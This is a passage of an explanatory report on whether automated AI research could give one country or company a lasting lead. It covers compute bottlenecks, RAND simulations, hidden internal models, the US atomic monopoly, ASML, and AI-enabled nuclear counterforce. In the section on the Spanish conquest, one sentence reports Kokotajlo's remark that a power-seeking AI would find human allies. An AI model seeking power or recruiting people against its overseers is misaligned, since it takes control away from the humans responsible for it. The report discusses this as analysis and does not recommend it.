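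Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labor can substitute for compute. In their basic model, the two are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier models.

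Chan and colleagues consider that question open. If experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and AI might learn to do this better. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

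Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. This points toward a bottleneck because, if the estimate is right, some of the gains appear only at large scale, and a company short of chips would struggle to find them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model from October, does not resolve the dispute. It examines when AI can replace human thinking in research and by design leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

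Training time could also be a limit, since training runs for frontier models can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, the fourth doubling takes three months, so after a year and a half software would be doubling faster than a company could train a new model. Companies could partly get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that would take them.

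### How strong the feedback is now

AI does only part of AI research today, so a value of r above 1 isn't enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out what else is needed. Let s be the percentage by which total research effort rises when software gets 1% better. With full automation, as in the example above, s is 1. With partial automation it is smaller, because human researchers don't become more numerous when the software improves. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips only if

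r × s > 1

They calculate that a one-point gain on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach the threshold. They estimate from AI engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers' reports could also overstate the effect, since faster coding helps little if a project is waiting for chips or a good idea.

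Feedback below the threshold still helps whoever has it. If r is 1.5 and a company's staff and chips stay the same, then without help from AI, each doubling of software quality takes 1.6 times as long as the last. With feedback at 60% of the threshold, roughly the level implied by the 9%, each doubling takes only 1.2 times as long as the last. A leader with better AI could therefore extend its lead over a follower for years without an intelligence explosion.

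There is plenty of evidence that AI is doing more of the work in AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The company also says that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

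People still do some AI research tasks better than AI. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecasting model by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

It is much less clear whether rising automation has made AI improve faster. IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up, though Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. Progress could stay steady despite rising automation if research is getting harder about as fast as AI makes it easier. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current trend.

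An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than with others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the other step.

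They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. Research on algorithms gives AI quick, clear feedback, such as whether a program runs faster. AI might therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms while getting better only slowly at running a factory or planning a military campaign. A country with this kind of lead would be far ahead in AI research but less far ahead in the abilities that make the lead valuable.

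### RAND's simulated contests

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, which the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma published in February 2026, models what happens when such a lead spreads into an economy. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The model contains three ways for an early lead to grow:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the development of AI directly.
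- In a "development flywheel", wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, which encourages still wider use.
- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers, uses more AI as a result, learns from that use and earns more income.

Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions over 20 simulated years and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start out equal, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that threshold. About 40 to 60% of the runs reached it, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those runs, better AI directly sped up AI development. Of the other 82 runs that reached the threshold, the hardware moat accounted for 80 and the flywheel for two. The flywheel rarely worked alone because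 growing use of AI soon ran into a shortage of hardware.

Many other runs diverged only slightly. In the runs where the gap kept growing but stayed below the threshold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged 1.3 times the follower's.

A longer head start made very large gaps more common but hardly affected whether the two sides diverged. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. About 20% of runs converged however long the head start was. In this model, whether a lead fades depends on the strength of the feedback.

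These percentages depend on the ranges of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that the real contest will turn out this way. The range that matters most is for how the technology gap changes by itself. He let it do anything from shrink by 30% a year to grow by 50% a year, with every value in between equally likely. This choice made the gap grow by itself in about 62% of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall figure would therefore be of little use to someone who knew whether the real gap tends to grow or shrink by itself.

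The upper limit of 50% depends on three assumptions: that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts toward the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains as a gap after followers copy the rest. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 21%, and the gap would be self-reinforcing in about 41% of runs instead of 62%.

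The model also assumes that followers learn slowly. Even at the fastest rate Sytsma allowed, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. At the rate in Gan's example, it would take about five months. Sytsma's gap covers more technology than the best AI models, so it should close more slowly, but his range includes no rate close to the one Gan inferred for AI companies.

He then tested how a follower could respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" means slowing the leader's research and its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules for government purchases. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

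| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap in runs with an intelligence explosion, it delayed the gap by a little over a year. The gap took a median of about 10 years to open. Starting denial earlier helped, but even then it prevented the gap only about a quarter of the time. The figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. They also assume that the follower can restrict the leader's hardware, which China could hardly do today because the most capable chips come from American and allied companies.

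Sytsma notes that the model tracks income, not military power. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners stay in control of it.

### What the follower gains

Followers would be able to automate their research too. Sytsma argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. This would apply to an automated AI researcher, which a Chinese company might build independently, distill from an American model or steal.

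A company that can automate AI research still needs chips to run its AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. A company with a quarter of that compute would still have an enormous research staff but would progress more slowly than the leader.

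How much this matters depends on r. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's two years after the leader automates its research. The follower automates six months after the leader, starting from the same level, and neither copies the other. The calculation uses a first doubling time of six months for the leader and Gan's assumption that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

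| r | Follower with equal compute | Follower with a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 62 |

If r is 0.7, the follower with equal compute gradually catches up in relative terms, and the follower with a quarter of the leader's compute never falls more than about fivefold behind. If r is 1.5, the leader pulls away from both, and much faster from the one with less compute. In that case, automated research would turn an advantage in compute into a growing advantage in software, as Anthropic predicts.

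The leader may not automate AI research as fast as it could. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to IFP, the letter is based partly on the claim that automating AI research would pose serious risks. If the companies or the government slowed automated research because of those risks, they would also slow the process that is supposed to make the lead permanent.

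### Models kept for internal use

Companies use their best systems internally first, so research could accelerate before anyone outside noticed. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could substantially automate their research without outsiders knowing, because voluntary reports are patchy and existing laws either don't properly cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

As AI progress accelerates, a fixed delay in releasing models hides a larger difference between a company's internal and public software. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, a company that releases everything two months late initially has internal software 1.2 times as good as its public version. Two years later, it is 2.7 times as good. Estimates of China's lag based on released models could then stay at six months while the real gap in capability grew.

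A company that keeps its best AI private gives up sales that would help pay for the chips its automated researchers need. It might earn enough from older models, but only if no competitor sold something better. The incentive to withhold a model is therefore strongest for a company already well ahead of its domestic rivals.

IFP is concerned that a widening gap between internal and public models would concentrate power in the leading company. The company would control any hidden lead, and the US government could use that lead against a rival only if it knew about the internal model and had access to it.

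## What earlier technological leads did

Nobody has yet automated AI research, so forecasts of how long a lead in it would last rely on earlier technologies. The closest case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. It began with the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In between, many well-informed Americans tried to predict how long the monopoly would last.

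### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In April 1945, before the first atomic test, Secretary of War Stimson told President Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States could not stay there alone indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*). In September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he estimated that the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to catch up. His successor, Patterson, explained in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that this range came from the scientists, industrialists and officers who had built the bomb.

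In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program, expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even.

The historian Michael Gordin collects many later forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) traces those made by American intelligence in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The CIA's director told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and most probable in mid-1953.

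| Date | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 1948–49, if the race began in August 1945 |
| September 1945 | Stimson | 1949–65 |
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
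| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | about 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
| October 1946 | American intelligence | 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| July 1949 | CIA, armed services and other agencies | mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Franck Report's upper figure of four years was almost exactly right. The Soviet test came on August 29, 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. But "overcoming a head start" could mean several things, and Gordin finds the same vagueness in most of the forecasts. A forecaster who said "five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People also kept repeating "five years" as time passed.

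US intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Analysts first gave a range of 1950 to 1953, then settled on 1953. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr, 2009). That estimate was off by nearly four years, almost as long as the US monopoly had lasted.

### Why the best-informed man guessed worst

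Groves knew more about the American program than anyone else, and his forecasts were among the furthest off. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces these forecasts to conversations with American industrialists in May and June 1945. An official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, told Groves that the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. A vice president of Union Carbide thought that without American know-how they would need at least ten years to build a uranium enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that after hearing such testimony, a government committee put the American lead in production facilities at three to ten years.

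Unlike most of the scientists, Groves also knew that an Anglo-American trust secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks this hampered the Soviets, as did their ruined industry. But he thinks Groves overlooked Stalin's power to starve the civilian economy to pay for the bomb and to seize factories in Eastern Europe to help build it.

The intelligence analysts also trusted controls over materials. The Soviet Union's uranium ore was of lower quality than the ore the United States could get, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment that might help process it. According to Steury, the analysts believed these measures were working, and that belief probably pushed their estimates towards 1953.

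Intelligence analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce uranium metal on a large scale. In January 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to turn uranium ore into metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets could not have enough ore to use all that calcium, but Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals.

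A State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate shows a similar blind spot. Its author wrote that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they made it only in heavy-water reactors. He did not rule out that they had reactor-grade graphite, the material for the other main design, but he had heard no rumors of it, even though a Soviet graphite reactor had already been running for a year.

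The uranium shortage did delay the Soviet bomb, which gives some support to the case for keeping chips from China. But the strength of the controls is not a reliable way to predict how long a lead will last. Estimates of China's computing power depend on similar guesses about smuggling and domestic production.

### What spying saved

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union a year or two, according to Burr, who takes the figure from the historian David Holloway. By that estimate, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without them. Spying therefore explains most of Szilard, Bethe and Seitz's error but only part of the CIA's, because the agency's most probable date would still have been about two to three years too late.

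Steury notes that as late as 1950, American intelligence analysts denied that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project. They also gave too little weight to what the Soviets had learned legally. The American government had published a technical history of the project in 1945, and Hiroshima had proved that the bomb worked. Franck and his colleagues had argued against revealing the bomb early, partly because rivals who did not know that it could be built would enter the race only reluctantly.

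### A monopoly without domination

Some American leaders expected the atomic monopoly to give them power over the Soviet Union. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Groves believed it would bring a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviets "more manageable". But Stimson told Truman that the bomb could not be used directly to force change within Russia, and that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make the Soviets more suspicious and speed up their own program.

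Events fit Stimson's view better. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States answered the blockade with an airlift.

One reason for American restraint was that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) lists nine bombs in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, three years into the four-year monopoly. None was ready for use, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon expected a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

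The United States first had a monopoly on atomic bombs, then a lead in numbers that took years to build and outlasted the monopoly. Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. By then the United States had more than 400. Yet the loss of the monopoly changed what both sides were prepared to do well before the Soviet Union caught up. It helped to prompt a huge increase in American military spending and, in Burr's account, emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

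A more ruthless government might have used the nuclear monopoly. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and replaced its bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. A third thought the United States would not have risked a 50% chance of destruction even for a 50% chance of ruling the world. The skeptics have the stronger argument for 1946, when the United States had so few bombs. Their argument would be less certain if the monopoly had lasted until 1953, as the CIA expected, because the United States had over a thousand bombs by then.

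The bomb also gave the United States a lead in only one weapon. It did not improve American tanks or intelligence, and it did not help physicists design the next bomb. People who think AI will be decisive expect a lead in nearly every technology at once, so the four years from 1945 are weak evidence of how a country would behave with that advantage.

### British machines and Ding's argument

Britain tried to protect a broader lead. For most of the 18th century and into the 19th, it barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating to work in foreign industry, and from 1774 Parliament also banned exports of textile machinery. It lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and ended restrictions on most machinery exports in 1843.

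The bans did not fully work because much of the technology was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills and went home to have a power loom built. Even after its machines were copied, Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth until the First World War, more than a century after Slater's mill opened, because it also had cheap coal, experienced workers and merchants all over the world.

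*Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that the machinery in which Britain led spread abroad despite efforts to prevent it, because the underlying forces favored convergence. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2026 interview with the bank UBS that national power depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, than on spreading it from leading laboratories to ordinary firms.

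Ding draws on three industrial revolutions. Britain's early lead in steam power gave way to American and German dominance, and the United States later outpaced Japan in computing because it spread computers more widely through its economy. He attributes such success to "skill infrastructure", the schools, standards and institutions that produce large numbers of competent engineers. For AI, he would count the people who can adapt an open model to a particular company's work, rather than the few who can build a frontier model.

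On this argument, arriving first in AI would bring little lasting power by itself. But Ding thinks the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China, because Chinese firms lag well behind in using cloud computing and digitizing their records. He worries more about American restrictions on foreign students, since access to software engineers from around the world was one of the country's decisive advantages over Japan.

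The weakness of his argument is that it rests on a few cases, all involving technologies that were slow to take effect. Steam and electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures, which gave followers time to train engineers. An AI that could do an engineer's work might remove much of the need for that training. But firms would still have to reorganize their work around it, and a shortage of chips would limit how many copies of it a country could run.

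### A lead that has lasted

The Dutch company ASML is the best example of a technological lead that has not eroded. It is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines around 2019, and ASML's old rivals, Nikon and Canon, do not sell them.

Each ASML machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, then steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. A rival could not copy the machines from blueprints alone, because much of the knowledge lies in the experience of specialist suppliers and in what ASML learns from machines running in customers' factories. There are also only a few buyers for the machines, which cost well over $100 million each, and a second supplier would have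 to spend billions before winning its first customer.

Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, which gives China strong reasons to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a laboratory in Shenzhen build a prototype, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

Thousands of small process improvements and enough orders to pay for the next generation of factories similarly protect TSMC's lead in making the chips.

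Neither ASML nor TSMC was first. American and Japanese companies led the lithography market when ASML started in 1984, and researchers in Japan and in American national laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet light. Intel led chipmaking for decades before TSMC passed it in the late 2010s. The difficulty of the manufacturing protects ASML's and TSMC's leads, and AI models have much less of that protection. A model's weights are a file that can be copied, and a researcher can memorize many of the methods behind them, as Slater memorized the designs of spinning machines. A lead in advanced chips is more like ASML's, which favors the view that chips decide how long an AI lead lasts.

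### Pioneers and survivors

Economists and marketing scholars have studied the same question among companies. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery wrote that a pioneer can keep its lead by learning faster or protecting its inventions, by taking scarce resources before others want them, and by winning customers who find it costly to switch. They also wrote that followers can copy the pioneer's work more cheaply, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit changes in technology that an established firm is slow to accept.

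Of the factors on this list, the three main views of AI leads stress different ones. People who expect the lead to grow stress learning, those who expect it to shrink stress cheap copying, and those who trust export controls stress a scarce resource. In a 1998 reassessment, Lieberman and Montgomery linked the value of being first to a firm's other strengths. A company good at research may gain by moving early, while one good at manufacturing or marketing may do better to follow.

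The statistics that long seemed to favor pioneers were probably biased. Studies of business databases found that pioneers had average market shares of around 30%, but many of these databases included only surviving companies and relied on managers to say whether their own firm had been a pioneer. Suppose ten companies each open a new market, five fail, and the other five each end up with 20% of their market. The average pioneer's share is 10%, but a survey of survivors will find 20%. The survey will be further off if successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers.

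In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used accounts written at the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that pioneers led only 11% of the categories. Chux disposable diapers, for example, were on sale for decades before Pampers, which many people think of as the first. The companies that led these markets early in their growth did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

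Most of these products were consumer goods, which cannot help design their successors as AI might. The numbers are better evidence about AI companies than about countries. But the bias that Golder and Tellis found can also affect arguments from history. People who look for decisive leads remember the inventors who went on to dominate, while people who expect leads to erode can make the opposite mistake by choosing only famous leads that ended.

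### Is AI one more technology?

If AI resembles steam, electricity and computers, these cases suggest that rivals will learn the main ideas within a few years at most, that leads in difficult manufacturing may last for decades, and that countries that use the technology widely will gain the most. Nothing in the record suggests that the first country to develop it would rule the others. The American lead fits this pattern so far, with Chinese models about half a year behind and Chinese chips much further behind.

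People who expect an intelligence explosion reject the comparison with earlier technologies because none of them did research. Grace asked her readers why intelligence should explode when money, which people can also invest to get more, grows at a steady rate. One reader answered that modern growth looks steady only to people living with it, and would look explosive to someone from a premodern economy. Growth has therefore already broken from its past pattern once, and a forecaster in 1700 who relied on past growth would have missed the change.

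The Industrial Revolution is a weak precedent for a permanent lead. Britain industrialized first and acquired an enormous empire, but the United States and Germany had overtaken its industry by the First World War. They had a century to catch up, though, while a follower in AI might have only months if AI research accelerated itself.

Christiano, who expects gradual progress, agreed with Bostrom in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. For example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, though he thought this unlikely. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

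Other readers cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of sudden superiority, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Critics pointed out that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that many local people joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power would also find human allies. Spain's steel, horses and ocean-going ships came from thousands of years of separate development, and the Aztecs had only two years between the Spaniards' arrival and the fall of their capital. The comparison holds only if an intelligence explosion could open a gap that large within months between two countries that now use much the same technology.

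## Whether a lead would give power over a nuclear-armed rival

Unlike the Aztecs, who had no way to strike back at Spain, Russia and China could destroy American cities even after losing most of their armed forces, so the United States would still have reason to fear them even if it had far better AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that neither Cold War superpower could attack the other without expecting a devastating *second strike*, a retaliation with whatever weapons had survived.

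An AI lead is decisive against a nuclear-armed rival only if it lets the leader prevent nuclear retaliation or withstand it. The blogger pimpale (Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation) describes three ways this could happen. The rival's leaders might be unable or unwilling to order retaliation, the attacker might have destroyed their weapons, or the attacker might survive the retaliation with missile defenses or shelters. For each route to domination, he asks how mature the technology is, what the leader must build, how long the leader must keep its advantage, and how the rival can respond.

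### Finding every submarine and launcher

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming first strike possible in the mid-2030s, though only for the United States or China. He assumes AI that does nearly all routine office work and most programming, but not superintelligence. This AI would make satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper to design and build. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare the strike.

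The best time to strike would be in peacetime, without warning. Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports don't move, and Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons until tension rises. The attacker would then have to search only for the few submarines on patrol, but it would have to find all of them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If five submarines were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of sinking each one, its chance of sinking all five would be 0.95⁵, or 77%.

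In an interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes what a country would have to build to find and track them. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would search down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only from time to time.

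Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and drones have limited endurance. A defender can jam sensors, sabotage the ones near its coast, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

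That forecast may not hold if AI greatly speeds up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. At that pace, Stefanick's 20 years would take two. But the scenario assumes the tenfold speed-up and doesn't explain how tests at sea could run that fast.

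Truck-mounted missiles are easier to find than submarines. AI already sorts through satellite images well, and an attacker with nuclear weapons doesn't need an exact position, only an area small enough to bombard. But Lalwani points out that hiding a truck is also cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or use tunnels. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help with deception more than with detection. If so, better AI on both sides could leave an attacker less certain of its targets.

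### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defenses would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few it missed. Existing defenses are far too small for this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose one surviving submarine launches 200 warheads. Even if interceptor misses were independent and the submarine launched no decoys, the United States would need 2,000 interceptors, ten per warhead, for a 93% chance of stopping them all. Each warhead would have about a one in 3,000 chance (0.45¹⁰) of getting through.

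Pimpale proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many are needed in orbit because at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. His argument that a superpower could afford them depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million, the defense loses. He suggests AI could reverse this by cutting the cost of interception to $100,000.

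His evidence supports a smaller saving. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which in his example would only make interception as expensive as the missile. He also looks at what two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend their money on:

| Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% |
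| Production and launch | 31–51% |

If AI made everything in the first two rows free and left production unchanged, total cost would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become 70 to 80% cheaper. Some of that reduction is plausible, since production includes a lot of engineering work. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But his numbers don't show that savings of this size are possible for a whole weapon.

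The reversal also requires the rival's costs to stay the same. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly half a year, and the preparations Pimpale describes take two to five years. If that lag holds, China would have equally good AI for its own decoys, missiles and submarines long before an American shield was ready. The plan requires a lead of years, or one that grows while the leader builds the shield.

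Even a perfect missile defense would leave a rival other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Winter-Levy mentions that a state could smuggle small weapons into a rival's territory in advance.

### Cutting the chain of command

An attacker might stop the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast can reach inland targets in under ten minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. Cyberattacks could delay the response further by blinding early-warning systems or disrupting messages.

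Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system, and also the hardest to assess. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, which run on different frequencies and software. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An intruder would probably have to stay inside a rival's network for a long time, and if discovered, might appear to be starting a war. The intruder also couldn't test its malware on the real network, only on a model built from incomplete knowledge.

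Silencing a government doesn't necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead.

### When a few warheads get through

Experts disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academic specialists think that losing several cities is unacceptable, so destroying 90% of an arsenal brings little advantage. American policy has long followed *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A country that could limit its losses might threaten war more credibly, even if it never wanted to fight one.

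This disagreement matters because AI is far more likely to produce a partial advantage than a perfect one. Winter-Levy describes disputes between nuclear powers as contests of nerve, which usually favor the side that cares more about the outcome. If AI reduced the number of warheads China could land on the United States from 300 to five, Washington could probably press harder over trade or a distant conflict. Threatening the survival of the Chinese government would still be an enormous risk, because that government would have little left to lose. The advantage would give the United States real power over China, but much less than the complete world domination Bostrom describes.

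### Mythos as a test

Anthropic has held an unusually large lead in AI hacking capability since spring 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and no Chinese model had matched it by late November.

The partners had time to find and repair flaws in their own software before a rival had a model good enough to find the same ones. Some of this protection spreads beyond the partners, because a repair to a widely used program also reaches its users in China. An attacker gains only from flaws that nobody else has found and repaired.

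The lead did not visibly bring power over China. When Anthropic concluded that summer that Alibaba was distilling its models, it banned accounts. Washington wrote a licensing rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. No government is publicly known to have used Mythos to force a concession from a nuclear power.

This is weak evidence against cyber domination, because a company has no authority to attack another country and a government that used such a model for spying would keep quiet about it. Mythos may also not be good enough. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that vulnerability discovery like Mythos's could confuse or delay one. The case does show that a lead in hacking doesn't turn into political power by itself. Someone has to decide to use it against targets that matter and accept the risk of retaliation.

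### Weeks or years

Anthropic has argued that a government that gained a new ability to find software vulnerabilities could use it within weeks. This is believable for espionage, since intelligence agencies already employ hackers and need no new factories. But a disarming strike also needs satellites, interceptors and crews who have practiced with them.

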